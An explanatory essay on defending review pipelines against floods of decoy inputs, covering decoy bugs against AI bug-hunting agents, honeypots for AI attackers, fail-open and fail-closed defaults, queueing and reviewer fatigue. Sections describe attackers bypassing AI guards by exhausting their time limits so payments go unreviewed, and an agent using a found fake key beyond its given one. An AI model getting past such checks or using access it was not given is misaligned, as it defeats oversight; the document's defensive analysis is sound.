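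Some honest senders cannot produce proof. A customer may notice a break-in to their account but not know how it happened, and a researcher may find a flaw in a power plant's control software that nobody can safely demonstrate. A strict proof requirement turns these people away, even though their reports may be among the most urgent. The defender can reserve a small, fixed share of the reviewers' time for reports without proof, and accept them from senders who have a good record or pay a refundable deposit. A flood of unproven reports then delays other unproven reports, but not those that come with a working test.

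## Using decoys against automated attackers

Attackers also have to screen, because they must confirm that a flaw in a program is real before they can exploit it. Most programs contain far more code that looks dangerous than code that is, and the program's owner can make screening harder by planting decoys.

AI agents can now do this search by reading a program's source code and running it to test whatever looks suspicious. APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026) describes one such system, whose rule is "Hypothesize statically, validate by execution".

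### The cost of checking a suspicion

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify*, measured how long an AI agent spends forming suspicions about software flaws and checking them. They recorded 300 runs in which the language model Qwen3.8-Flash looked for flaws in open-source projects, and had a second agent label each step. Checking took 73.8% of the time and forming suspicions took 7.3%. On average, checking one suspicion took 11.1 times as long as forming it. These figures probably overstate the gap somewhat, because the researchers counted ambiguous steps as checking.

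On average, the agent formed 32 suspicions per run, began checking 24 and gave up on 15 of those before reaching a conclusion. Time it spends on a false suspicion therefore leaves less time for the others, some of which may be real flaws.

### Building a decoy that wastes time

The effort that one decoy should waste is:

expected effort = chance that the agent checks the decoy × average effort if it does

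Suppose a program contains five decoys, the agent has a 60% chance of checking each one, and each check takes 25 minutes. The agent then spends an average of 75 minutes on decoys, or 42% of a three-hour search.

A good decoy must attract the agent and be slow to rule out. These aims can conflict, because a complicated condition in front of dangerous code takes longer to analyze but may convince the agent that the code can never run.

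Zhang and colleagues' system, RedHerring, builds each decoy from two parts. The first is a series of functions, modeled on a real flaw in other software, that appears to carry outside input to a dangerous operation. The second is a condition that no input can meet, so the operation never runs. An AI agent then adapts the decoy to look like the surrounding code.

The owner must be able to prove that the condition is impossible without letting the attacker do the same. For example, the code might continue only if the square of an input number leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 77. The owner knows that 77 is 7 × 11. Any number that leaves 6 when divided by 77 also leaves 6 when divided by 7, but squares divided by 7 leave only 0, 1, 2 or 4, so no input can meet the condition.

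Because 77 is easy to factor, RedHerring uses numbers of about 600 digits, which nobody knows how to factor in a reasonable time. The owner keeps the two factors as a private certificate and can use them to rule out the decoy at once. The remainder must be impossible for both factors, as 6 is for 7 and 11. If it were impossible for only one, a quick calculation would expose it.

### The RedHerring experiment

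Zhang and colleagues tested five AI models on 70 program versions from 33 open-source projects. Each model searched every version for flaws twice, once unchanged and once with five decoys added, under the same limits of three hours and 300 rounds. A flaw counted only if the model supplied an input that crashed the program.

With decoys, the models found 38.7% (GLM-5.3) to 60.4% (Qwen3.8-Flash) fewer real flaws. They devoted 30.6% to 51.5% of their output to the decoys, and the models that devoted more had larger drops in real flaws found.

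In further tests with Qwen3.8-Flash, removing either part of the decoy made it less effective. Harmless code behind a simple condition took up more of the agent's output than either partial decoy but reduced its findings the least, because the agent read the code and found nothing suspicious to check. Going from three decoys to five reduced findings more than going from one to three, so using more than five might work better.

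The researchers also warned Qwen3.8-Flash that the code might contain decoys. In the code with decoys, it found 37.2% fewer flaws than an equally warned agent found in the unchanged code. The warning reduced the effort spent on decoys, but it also led the agent to find fewer flaws in the unchanged code, probably because it dismissed real flaws as decoys.

Recognizing a decoy did not always stop an agent from returning to it. While searching OpenSC, a program for smart cards, Qwen3.8-Flash noticed the added files at step 10 of 300 and decided at step 15 to ignore them. It was still reconsidering them after step 200 and finished with one confirmed flaw.

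Each configuration ran only once, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but all five models showed a large reduction. The tests did not include Claude or GPT models because those refuse this kind of work. The results therefore do not show how much decoys would slow an attacker who got around those refusals.

### What a fixed checking budget loses

If a checker has a fixed budget and its findings are proportional to its effort, decoys that absorb a given share of its effort reduce its findings by the same share. In the experiment, its findings fell by somewhat more than that.

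| Agent | Share of output spent on decoys | Reduction in real flaws found |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 30.6% | 38.7% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 51.5% | 60.4% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, warned about decoys | About 30% | 37.2% |

The reason for the extra loss is unclear. The calculation may explain part of it, because program versions with many flaws are weighted more heavily in the last column than in the middle one.

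The number of decoys poorly predicts their effect. Qwen3.8-Flash formed about 32 suspicions per run, so five decoys would make up about 14% of the total. The model spent 51.5% of its output on them, nearly four times that share. The dilution formula assumes random selection and equal checking times, so it would greatly underestimate the effect of such decoys.

In a study of human attackers, simpler decoys had an effect more in proportion to their number. Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues (2021), in *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception*, analyzed attacks by 123 professional security testers on a network of 50 real computers. For about half of the testers, the network also contained 50 decoys that looked real in a scan but could not be broken into. The decoys made up half of the machines and drew 52% of the commands that named a machine. Testers who faced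 decoys targeted about 23 real machines on average, compared with 32 for the other testers.

A defender whose own reviewers face decoys should therefore record how much time they spend on items that turn out to be harmless, as well as the number of such items. A time limit per item also helps. In the earlier example, a 10-minute limit would cut the expected waste from 75 minutes to 30, though reviewers would also give up on some harmful items that take longer to confirm.

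### How attackers could adapt

The warned agent knew that decoys might exist but not what they looked like. Telling an attacker what to look for can make a large difference. In *Rouxii*, Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis (2026) tested AI attackers on networks containing fake servers. The attackers identified 19% of the fakes without help and 97% when their instructions explained the telltale signs.

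An attacker who has read about RedHerring could tell an agent to skip code that depends on calculations with enormous constants. Zhang and colleagues argue that the agent would then also miss real flaws behind similar conditions. That may be a serious loss in encryption software, but the attacker would lose little in programs that read images or text, which rarely contain such calculations.

The researchers also withheld some useful tools. They removed the project's version history, whereas a real attacker could often compare the code with an older release and see what the owner had added. They also banned brute-force searches and fuzzers, which are programs that feed software huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. A fuzzer detects bugs by crashes rather than by how the code looks, so decoys that never crash should hinder it very little.

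An attacker could identify some decoys by brute force, without factoring anything. In the paper's example from the network analysis program Wireshark, the impossible condition depends on a 32-bit number, which has only about 4.3 billion possible values. At a million tries a second, a computer could test them all in about 72 minutes.

An attacker can also use a larger budget to make up for the losses decoys cause. If findings grow in proportion to effort, offsetting the losses in the experiment would take 1.6 to 2.5 times as much effort. That could deter someone searching thousands of programs for easy targets, but probably not a government interested in one particular program. Attackers can also share a list of the decoys they have identified, so the owner would have to replace the decoys regularly.

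### Harm to maintainers and honest reviewers

Adding five decoys took an average of 69 minutes per program version and slowed the programs by less than 1%. But it increased the source code by 13.8%, which makes the program harder for developers to understand. A company can avoid this by working on a clean copy and adding decoys only to the version it releases, but an open-source project that develops its code in public would reveal the decoys by doing so.

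Decoys waste attackers' time, but they would also waste the time of honest researchers who look for flaws. Some researchers would report decoys as real flaws, adding to maintainers' workload. The owner can give trusted researchers a list of the decoys, but each recipient makes a leak more likely.

Decoys can also delay repairs. If outside researchers find half as many flaws, they report half as many, and attackers who find the rest can still exploit them. Owners benefit if they use the delay to search the clean copy and fix what they find, but a project that relies on outsiders to find its flaws could end up less secure. Zhang and colleagues measured how many flaws agents found but not how quickly owners fixed them, so it is unclear from their experiment whether the benefit or the harm is larger.

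*Chaff Bugs* (Hu, Hu and Dolan-Gavitt, 2018) describes an earlier technique that keeps the clutter out of the source code. It adds real bugs that an attacker can trigger but that can at worst crash the program. Some overwrite only memory the program never uses, and others can write only harmless values. The name refers to the foil strips that military aircraft drop to confuse radar.

RedHerring wastes an attacker's effort during the search for a flaw, while chaff bugs waste it later, when the attacker tries to turn a bug into a working attack. Chaff bugs must outnumber the real bugs so heavily that almost any bug an attacker finds is fake. Hu and colleagues put up to 2,000 at once into the web server nginx, which slowed more as the number grew. A popular tool for judging crashes rated all 2,864 chaff bugs they tested on it as exploitable or probably exploitable.

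Hu and colleagues added chaff bugs only to the compiled program, the version that computers run. They expected developers to reject deliberately buggy source code, and warned that later changes could make a harmless bug dangerous. The technique also suits only programs where a crash does not affect other users, such as web servers that restart automatically. The researchers acknowledged that attackers could learn to recognize chaff bugs, and left that problem for later work.

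### Honeypots

A honeypot is a fake target, such as a server with no real users, that helps defenders detect and study intruders. Honest users have no reason to touch it, so any contact is strong evidence of an attack. A honeypot can therefore be useful even if it wastes little of the attacker's time.

Researchers began building honeypots (decoy systems) for AI attackers in 2024. Reworr and Volkov (2024), in *LLM Agent Honeypot*, recorded 8,130,731 attack attempts in about three months and identified eight possible AI agents. Newer honeypots can also help identify which AI model is attacking. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026), in *Say Shibboleth*, built honeypots that require the attacker to write some text, such as an explanation of a requested change, before receiving fake credentials. They identified the right model out of 15 about 90% of the time by combining the writing style with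 the model name the attacker gave.

A defender can also use a honeypot to move an attacker away from the real system. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which an AI model reads a web application's code and plans fake pages and passwords for it. When a visitor uses one of these or attacks a predicted weak spot, the system sends all of that visitor's later requests to an isolated copy of the application. Planning costs about $2 per application.

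Sending suspicious visitors to a decoy copy of the application reduced successful attacks by Claude Opus 4.8 from 26 of 40 applications to five. ARTEX, an AI attack program that criminals and spies have used, broke into 35 of 60 applications without the defense and none in 51 valid runs with it. Many of its attacks still worked, but only on the copy. Roh and colleagues did not compare the design with blocking the same visitors, so the benefit may come mostly from detecting them early. The defense would also treat an attacker who changes identity as a new visitor.

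In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) made a similar comparison in a small test system. When the system exposed a real access key, an AI agent stole the protected records in all 20 sessions. It failed in all 20 sessions with the key removed and in all 20 with a fake key in its place. The fake key prevented no more thefts than removing the real key did, but it let the system identify and block the attacker in 19 sessions. In two earlier sessions with decoys beside the real key, another agent ignored the decoys and used the real key. Both agents ran on small models, so agents on stronger models may behave differently.

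Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Plugs Gap in Cyber-Deception Guidance*, which covers trials by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, reports that 90% of defenders keep their honeypots secret. They do so despite evidence that attackers become less confident when they know a company uses honeypots. In their study of security testers, Ferguson-Walter and colleagues found that decoys had the greatest effect on testers who had also been warned about possible deception. A defender can announce that decoys exist without revealing how to recognize them.

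AI also weakens the assumption that honest users never touch a honeypot. In one of Ghifiardi's tests, a legitimate AI agent that already had the correct key found a fake one, used it instead and lost its access. Ghifiardi therefore recommends responses that are easy to reverse, such as blocking the client for 15 minutes.

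## Deciding what happens when the queue is full

Filters, account limits and entry prices reduce the number of items that need a careful check, but a large enough flood can still exceed what a pipeline can handle. The pipeline reaches saturation when items arrive at least as fast as the checkers can work, though long delays can begin well before then. At saturation, the defender must let some items through unchecked, turn them away or make them wait, and should decide which before a flood starts.

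### How delay grows near capacity

In the simplest queue model, items arrive at random times and one checker takes them in order of arrival. If the checker can handle μ items a day on average and λ arrive, the average time from arrival to verdict, in days, is

1 / (μ − λ)

This table shows the result for a checker who can handle 100 items a day.

| Arrivals per day | Average time to a verdict | Average number of items waiting or under review |
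|---|---|---|
| 80 | 1.2 hours | 4 |
| 95 | 4.8 hours | 19 |
| 99 | 24 hours | 99 |
| 100 or more | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |

Items pile up even when the average arrival rate is below capacity, because arrivals bunch together. The checker can't save idle time from a quiet hour for a busy one, so it needs spare time afterward to catch up. If it can check 100 items a day, it has room for 20 more checks when 80 items arrive, but only one more when 99 arrive.

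An attacker can therefore cause delays without exceeding the team's capacity. Adding 15 decoys a day to a normal load of 80 eventually makes everyone wait four times as long, and costs 15 cents a day at one cent per item. The team still clears as many items as arrive, so tracking waiting time gives an earlier warning than tracking the number of items cleared.

The model assumes that arrivals are independent, checking times vary randomly around a fixed average, the queue has unlimited room, and nobody gives up waiting. Its averages apply only after the rates have stayed the same for weeks at 95 arrivals a day, or for about a year at 99.

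For a short, intense flood, it is more useful to subtract daily capacity from daily arrivals. If 150 items a day arrive for ten days, a checker that handles 100 a day falls 500 items behind. How long the damage lasts after the attacker stops depends on spare capacity. If arrivals return to 80 a day, the 20 spare checks a day clear the backlog in 25 days. If they return to 95, clearing it takes 100 days.

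### Failing open or failing closed

A system fails open if it lets unchecked items through when screening cannot keep up, and fails closed if it holds them back. AI companies use both designs. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes how Azure OpenAI, a service that runs OpenAI's models, fails open. If the content filter is down or too slow, the user's request still completes, with an error message saying that no filtering took place. Customers can make their own software fail closed by discarding any answer with this message.

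Claude Code, a programming agent from Anthropic, has an automatic mode in which a second AI model reviews actions before they run. If the review runs on Anthropic's servers and returns no verdict, for example because it timed out, Claude Code denies the action. The two companies are protecting against different harms, since an unfiltered answer may be offensive or dangerous to read, while an unreviewed action may delete files or send passwords to a stranger.

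The next table compares several policies on a day when 1,000 items arrive and reviewers can check 100. Of the 1,000 items, 90 are honest, 10 are harmful and 900 are decoys. The table assumes that reviewers always reach the right verdict.

| Policy | Harmful items that get through | Honest items that get through that day |
|---|---|---|
| Check 100 at random, let the rest through | 9 of 10 | 90 of 90 |
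| Check 100 at random, reject the rest | 0 | 9 of 90 |
| Check 100 at random, keep the rest waiting | 0 | 9 of 90, and the others over the next nine days |
| Check the most suspicious first, let the rest through (harmful items spread evenly among the top 200) | 5 of 10 | 90 of 90 |
| Check one item per sender, hold the rest (attacker has 10 accounts) | 0 | 90 of 90 |
| Check one item per sender, hold the rest (attacker has 910 accounts) | 0 | 9 of 90 |
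| Check everything with ten times the capacity | 0 | 90 of 90 |

Rejecting unchecked items stops every harmful one but also turns away 81 of the 90 honest ones. An attacker can therefore shut down the service for $9, the price of 900 decoys at one cent each. Keeping unchecked items in line is easier on honest users, and it works well if a verdict is still useful a week later. But new honest items join the same line, so the flood also delays people who arrive after it.

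Which default is better depends on the damage each kind of mistake does. If letting a harmful item through costs M and holding back an honest one costs D, the defender should hold unchecked items when

number of harmful items × M > number of honest items × D

In the example, that means holding them if M is more than nine times D. Decoys do not appear in the formula because neither releasing nor holding them does any damage. A defender who counts decoys as honest would hold items only if M were more than 99 times D. An attacker could then add decoys to make that defender release items instead of holding them.

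M is small when the defender can undo the harm later. A website can fail open during a flood, publishing all comments and deleting the bad ones the next day. Nobody can recall a leaked customer database or restore a deleted backup, so actions that could cause such losses should fail closed. But delay can also do permanent damage. For example, a bank's fraud warning is much less useful if it arrives after the money has gone.

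Sometimes the defender can allow only the reversible part of an action. An email service can deliver a message with its links disabled, and a marketplace can accept an order but hold the payment for a day. An AI agent can make its changes to a copy of the files, leaving the originals untouched until the changes are reviewed.

Defenders can also save review capacity by exempting actions that can do little harm. OpenAI's programming agent Codex runs in a sandbox that limits which files and networks it can reach, and a separate AI reviewer examines only actions that would cross that boundary. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from OpenAI's internal use in which 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer examined the other 720 and denied seven. If too many routine actions need review,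 *Auto-review* recommends making narrow exceptions to the sandbox's limits, such as allowing access to one more folder, rather than teaching the reviewer to approve those actions. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge, however, that the reviewer never sees harmful actions that stay inside the sandbox.

### Choosing which items to check

When unchecked items get through, reviewers should start with those where a check prevents the most expected damage per minute. An item with a 1% chance of doing $10,000 of damage has an expected loss of $100. If it takes ten minutes to check, that is $10 per minute. An item with a 20% chance of doing $100 of damage has an expected loss of only $20, but if it takes one minute to check, that is $20 per minute, so it should come first.

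When the system holds unchecked items, the harmful ones are already contained, so reviewers should start with the items whose delay would most harm an honest sender. Suspicion scores are a poor guide to that order, and so are senders' claims of urgency, because an attacker can mark every decoy urgent.

Attackers can build decoys that rank high on almost any score they understand. Checking some items at random limits the damage. If 20 of the 100 daily checks in the example go to random items, each item has at least a 2% chance of being checked, even when decoys fill the top of the ranking.

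When the queue is full, the defender has to choose which items to drop. Turning away new arrivals protects people who have already waited, but an attacker can fill the queue first. Dropping the oldest items keeps the newest ones, which suits alerts about a break-in that is still under way, but an attacker can push an alert out by sending decoys after it. If the defender drops items at random, an attacker no longer gains from good timing but still gains from sending more items.

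The same problem arises in security logs, the records that investigators use to reconstruct an attack. CSF Tools' *AU-5*, which reproduces a US government standard, lists three possible responses when a log runs out of space: overwriting the oldest records, shutting the system down or stopping the recording. An intruder who can fill the log could exploit any of these to erase earlier traces, cause an outage or act unrecorded. The standard therefore requires that staff be alerted when logging fails, within a time the organization sets.

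Giving each sender a separate share of capacity is the most effective policy in the table as long as the attacker has few accounts. Reviewers take one item from each sender in turn, so an account that submits 91 items mostly delays its own. If the attacker can easily get many accounts, the defender can set shares for groups instead. Reserving 80 of the 100 checks for established senders protects them from a flood of new accounts, but honest newcomers must then compete with the flood for the other 20.

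Strict shares lengthen delays on ordinary days. Suppose the defender takes a queue with 80 arrivals a day and capacity for 100 checks, and splits it into two queues, each with 40 arrivals and capacity for 50 checks. The average time to a verdict doubles from 1.2 to 2.4 hours, because a checker in one queue can be idle while items wait in the other. A better rule guarantees each group its share but lends unused checks to other groups until the group needs them.

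Extra capacity helps most when the system is only just overloaded. At 99 arrivals a day, raising capacity from 100 checks to 101 eventually cuts the average delay from 24 hours to 12. Against a flood of 1,000 items, one more check a day makes almost no difference. Renting more computers for an AI checker may take only minutes, but automatic expansion lets the attacker run up the defender's bill, so it needs a spending limit. The defender still has to choose what happens when the system reaches that limit.

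### Random inspection as a deterrent

Checking a small random sample can also deter people from sending harmful items, if they lose enough when caught. Game theorists use inspection games, which grew out of arms control research in the 1960s, to study how often an inspector needs to check.

Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, uses the example of ticket checks on public transport in Munich. A passenger who buys a ticket loses the fare, while one who doesn't risks a fine. Buying is cheaper on average if

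inspection rate × fine > fare

With a fare of €3 and a fine of €60, inspectors need to check more than 5% of passengers to make fare dodging unprofitable. Avenhaus found that the model's inspection rate roughly matched the real figures in Munich. The model predicts that fines should cover the cost of inspections, but in 1997 the city treasurer complained that they covered only about half. Avenhaus says this was partly because habitual fare dodgers often recognized the inspectors in time. Senders who can predict which items reviewers will open have the same advantage.

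Inspectors also make mistakes. The model in *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) includes a chance that an inspection fails to catch a violator. For a screening pipeline, the condition for deterrence then becomes

inspection rate × chance that a check catches the cheating × loss to the cheater > gain from cheating

The loss includes the gain itself if a caught cheater has to give it up.

In a hypothetical online marketplace, a fraudulent listing earns the seller $20, and reviewers recognize 70% of the fraudulent listings they open. A seller they catch loses the $20 and the account.

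| Value of the account | Total loss to a caught seller | Inspection rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| $480 | $500 | 5.7% |
| $10 | $30 | 95% |
| $5 | $25 | More than 100%, so deterrence is impossible |

If the marketplace checks 1,000 of its 10,000 daily listings, the inspection rate is 10%, which is enough to deter sellers with valuable accounts. An attacker who adds 10,000 decoy listings cuts the rate to 5%. Fraud then becomes profitable on average even for established sellers uninvolved in the flood. The marketplace can prevent this by keeping the inspection rate fixed for established sellers and letting it fall for new accounts, or by holding unchecked listings from new accounts.

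A single rate for everyone also wastes checks. Avenhaus notes that in arms control, inspections should be more frequent where violations are more profitable. A fraudulent listing worth $200 would need an inspection rate of 42% to deter the owner of a $480 account, compared with 5.7% for a listing worth $20.

The survey *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) describes how an inspector can benefit from announcing a strategy and committing to it. For example, a marketplace could announce that it checks 10% of listings but keep secret which ones. The announcement has to be credible, so the marketplace must make those checks even when it is busy.

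Deterrence fails once senders can see that the checks have run out. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) analyzes a game in which an inspector has fewer inspections than days and the other side sees each inspection. If the inspector commits to the best random schedule, the other side obeys the rules while inspections remain and is free to cheat afterwards.

With one inspection in three days and a penalty equal to the gain from cheating, the best schedule has a 25% chance of inspecting on the first day, 25% on the second and 50% on the third. The third day gets the highest chance because an early inspection leaves the remaining days unprotected. The other side still gets a chance to cheat safely half the time. A defender with a daily budget of checks should therefore hide how much is left and save some for the end of the day.

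Random inspection is the wrong defense against a single catastrophic item. If reviewers inspect 10% of items, an attacker who is not deterred succeeds at least 90% of the time, and the defender may get no second chance. The attacker may also value success far more than the account they would lose if caught. If success is worth $10 million, the threat of losing a $480 account deters the attacker only if reviewers inspect more than 99.99% of items, even if they never make a mistake. An attacker who uses a stolen account or cannot be traced loses even less.

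Research on nuclear smuggling reaches a similar conclusion. *Deterring the Smuggling of Nuclear Weapons in Container Freight* (Haphuriwat and colleagues, 2011) models terrorists who might smuggle a nuclear bomb into the United States. It finds that inspecting every container is probably necessary unless the country can credibly threaten severe retaliation, in which case partial inspection may be enough. *Modeling Credible Retaliation Threats in Deterring the Smuggling of Nuclear Weapons* adds that threats made in advance may not be credible, so deterrence can fail even after a government announces that it would retaliate. The defender has to check every item and hold back those still waiting when one miss would be catastrophic and the sender has little to lose.

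### Items that take too long to check

A single slow item can cause a backlog even without a flood. In the queue with 80 arrivals and 100 checks a day, an item that occupies the checker for four hours leaves about 13 others waiting, and the checker needs about 16 hours to catch up. With a limit of 30 minutes per item, fewer than two others would be left waiting, and the checker would catch up in about two hours.

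Automated guards need such limits too. *From Shield to Target* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that some inputs made AI guards use 13 to 63 times as many tokens as usual, and that attackers can bypass guards that let inputs through when they reach a resource limit. A fixed limit on computing time per check guarantees a minimum capacity whatever attackers send. For example, ten copies of a guard, each limited to 30 seconds per check, can always complete at least 20 checks a minute.

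The budget's safety depends on the default that applies when it runs out. Zhou and colleagues tested a 30-second limit on the guard of an AI agent that shopped online. When the default was to allow the action, the agent submitted a payment without any review. When the default was to block, the guard blocked 34 of 55 actions, and the agent completed three of ten tasks, compared with five without an attack. Zhou and colleagues conclude that a fixed limit changes how the system fails but doesn't prevent the failure.

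Their test applied the same default to every action. A guard could instead let the agent keep reading product pages after a timeout but require the user to confirm a payment. An attacker could still cause delays and extra confirmations, but could no longer use a timeout to get a payment through. Zhou and colleagues did not test this arrangement, and it needs a simple, fast rule that can tell a payment from a page view without running the slow guard.

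Each agent or customer should also have a separate budget. In another experiment, several agents shared one guard, and one slow check made harmless agents wait 113 to 146 seconds. If each agent has its own share of the guard's capacity, a slow check mainly delays the agent that triggered it.

The time limit will also cut off some legitimate items that take a long time to check. If 99.9% of checks on legitimate items finish within the limit, a service that checks 10,000 such items a day will see about ten of them time out. The defender can send items that time out to a slower check with its own small, fixed capacity, so that a flood of slow items delays only other slow items.

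A timeout is also weak evidence of bad intent. OpenAI's reviewer for Codex reports timeouts separately from denials, with a message to the agent that a timeout alone does not prove an action unsafe. The text that slowed the guard may have come from a web page the agent was reading. If a pipeline counts timeouts as flags and closes accounts after repeated flags, the page's author could get an honest user banned.

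## Keeping human reviewers accurate under heavy load

Reviewers miss some of the harmful items they open, an error that was left out of the comparison of policies for a full queue. A flood reduces the share of items that reviewers reach. It also makes them miss more of the harmful items they do open, because decoys make harmful items rarer among those they see and a long queue pushes them to work faster.

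### Why people miss rare items

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed in 2005 that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In their simulated baggage-screening task, participants missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025).

This rare-target effect comes on top of the base-rate problem, because rarity also raises the reviewer's own miss rate.

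Other researchers have found the effect in searches for letters, road hazards and skin lesions. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) showed that it also affects experienced mammographers in a working clinic. Rarity also matters for each kind of target separately. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a screening game with 78 forbidden items. Players found 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Reviewers may therefore be more likely to miss an attack that uses an unfamiliar method, even if they often see other attacks.

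Researchers still disagree about why people miss rare targets. People may stop searching sooner when they rarely find anything, or they may want stronger evidence before they report a target. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (2026) argues that their minds wander from the task. In some experiments, people got used to pressing the "absent" button and pressed it too fast. A button that lets reviewers undo their last decision would be an easy way to correct that kind of mistake.

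Sawyer and Hancock (2018), in *Hacking The Human*, found the same effect in email security. Participants did simulated office work with 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. Each participant at that rate saw only about three attacks, so the experiment is weak evidence of how any one person would do.

Sawyer and Hancock describe a "prevalence paradox", in which an automatic filter that stops most attacks makes people worse at catching the rest. They suggest that an attacker could cause this on purpose. A filter that mainly removes harmless items should have the opposite effect, because it raises the proportion of attacks among the items people see. The two-stage cascade described earlier raised it from 5% to 57%, but decoys that get past the filter lower it again.

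### Pace and shift length

*Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023) cites a study by Meuter and Lacherez of airport screeners who worked for up to 30 minutes at a time. At a slow pace, the share of test images they missed stayed stable. When they handled more than 5.4 images a minute, it rose from 6% to 8% after 20 minutes and 13% after 30.

Whether reviewers should hurry depends on what happens to the items they don't check. Suppose 2,000 items arrive and reviewers choose which to check at random. They can check 1,000 with a 6% miss rate or 1,200 with a 13% miss rate.

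| Pace | Harmful items that get through if the system releases unchecked items | Harmful items that get through if the system holds unchecked items |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 items checked | 53% | 3% |
| 1,200 items checked | 48% | 8% |

Faster review stops more harmful items if the system lets unchecked items through. But if the system holds unchecked items, faster review more than doubles the number of harmful items that get through, because reviewers approve some that would otherwise have stayed in the queue.

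The evidence for shorter shifts is weaker. EU rules limit continuous screening of passengers' bags to 20 minutes, but Buser and colleagues say this limit did not come from research on X-ray screening. They let 22 screeners at an international airport work for up to 60 minutes and compared them with 19 who kept to the 20-minute limit. Over four months, the longer sessions lowered detection only when the workload was high. Screeners in the 60-minute group could stop when they felt tired and averaged 35 minutes per session, so the result does not show that a compulsory hour would be safe.

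In a simulation by Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020), screeners' performance did not decline over 60 minutes, whether or not they took breaks, but those without breaks reported more distress. This evidence favors limiting the number of items per reviewer per hour over shortening every shift. All of it comes from X-ray images, though, and an hour of reading long bug reports may be more tiring.

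### Alert fatigue and informational denial of service

Alert fatigue sets in when people receive so many alerts, most of them false, that they stop examining them properly. The maintainers of curl faced a similar strain from AI-written bug reports, and so do people who must approve every action an AI agent takes. *RADAMS* (Huang and Zhu, 2021) cites a 2015 survey in which organizations spent an average of nearly 21,000 hours a year on false alarms, about the work of ten full-time employees.

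An attacker can deliberately cause alert fatigue, a tactic Huang and Zhu call informational denial of service. They model an operator monitoring an industrial plant. Real attacks and feints (their word for decoys) arrive in one stream at random times. Each triggers an alert with a label, such as high or low criticality, that only partly reveals whether the attack is real. The operator needs time to reach a verdict, and new alerts distract them. A program can make some alerts less noticeable, for example by removing the sound, so that the operator can finish inspecting the current one.

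The simplest version of the model shows why hiding alerts can help. It assumes that the operator drops the current inspection whenever a new alert appears. Let x be the time an inspection needs, divided by the average gap between alerts. If the program hides the next m alerts and the operator always reaches a verdict when given enough time, then:

chance of finishing = e^(−x) × (1 + x + x²/2! + … + x^m/m!)

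Suppose an inspection takes 20 seconds and an alert arrives every 10 seconds on average, so x is 2.

| Alerts hidden after each visible one | Chance of finishing an inspection | Inspections finished per 300 alerts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14% | 41 |
| 1 | 41% | 61 |
| 2 | 68% | 68 |
| 3 | 86% | 64 |
| 4 | 95% | 57 |

An operator who tries to look at all 300 alerts finishes only 41 inspections. Hiding two alerts after each visible one raises that to 68, although the operator never sees 200 of the alerts. Hiding more than two leaves the operator idle at times. If alerts arrive only every 20 seconds, hiding one after each visible alert doesn't help, and hiding more does harm.

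In this example, holding back new alerts until the operator finishes the current one would be even better. At 20 seconds each, the operator could then inspect about 150 of the 300 alerts. The system would still need a default for the other half and a way to interrupt the operator for an urgent alert.

Huang and Zhu tested a more detailed version in which a learning program chose how many alerts to hide. Alerts arrived every 6 to 15 seconds on average, and the program could hide up to three in a row. They measured risk as the expected penalties for unfinished inspections and missed alerts, minus rewards for correct verdicts. The program reduced risk by 20% for high-criticality alerts about physical equipment and by about 16% for the other three kinds of alert.

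These results come from a simulation with no human operators. The model uses general findings from psychology, such as the idea that people perform best under moderate stress. Huang and Zhu took the costs and inspection times from earlier literature and estimates. The 20% figure therefore shows that hiding alerts can help under plausible conditions, but not how much it would help a real team.

Hiding alerts also did not reduce the risk in the case most like a flood of cheap inputs, where a feint cost a tenth as much as a real attack and feints made up more than 80% of the stream. This is probably because the attacker's fixed budget is then enough to trigger an alert every 3.6 seconds or less. Even with three alerts hidden, the operator has only about 14 seconds for each inspection.

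A predictable rule for hiding alerts creates another weakness. If the program always hides the three alerts after a serious-looking one, an attacker can send a serious-looking decoy and start the real attack immediately afterwards. Hiding a random number of alerts makes the attack harder to time, and sending the hidden alerts to a second reviewer limits the damage.

### Batching and showing evidence

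Batching means giving reviewers a group of items to work through instead of interrupting them with each new one. Huang and Zhu cite evidence that people respond more slowly and less well when they divide their attention than when they handle things in sequence, so batching should reduce the harm that switching does to reviewers' work.

Sorting items into batches by suspicion may also counteract the rare-target effect. Suppose 10 of 1,000 items are harmful and a filter puts eight of them among the 100 most suspicious. Harmful items then make up 8% of that batch instead of 1%, so reviewers should miss a smaller share of them. But they make up only about 0.2% of the other 900, where reviewers will probably miss a larger share. The defender could give that second batch to different people, or hold its riskiest items until someone has time for a slower check.

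Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, list several simpler remedies that did not remove the rare-target effect, including a forced delay before answering, images shown in two halves, and live feedback on which parts of an image the person had not yet looked at. Filming people improved their detection overall but did not shrink the effect. Having two people check each item helped in one study but not in another, and it doubles the reviewing work.

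Reviewers may also do better if an automatic filter shows them its evidence instead of only a score. A score of 0.93 gives a reviewer nothing to check, but if the filter points to the log line where a program copied the password file, the reviewer can confirm or reject the suspicion in seconds. A quotation from the log is easy to verify, but an AI-written explanation can be fluent and wrong, and it may rely on text an attacker wrote. Showing evidence for flagged items also doesn't help with items the filter failed to flag.

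### AI triage and deference

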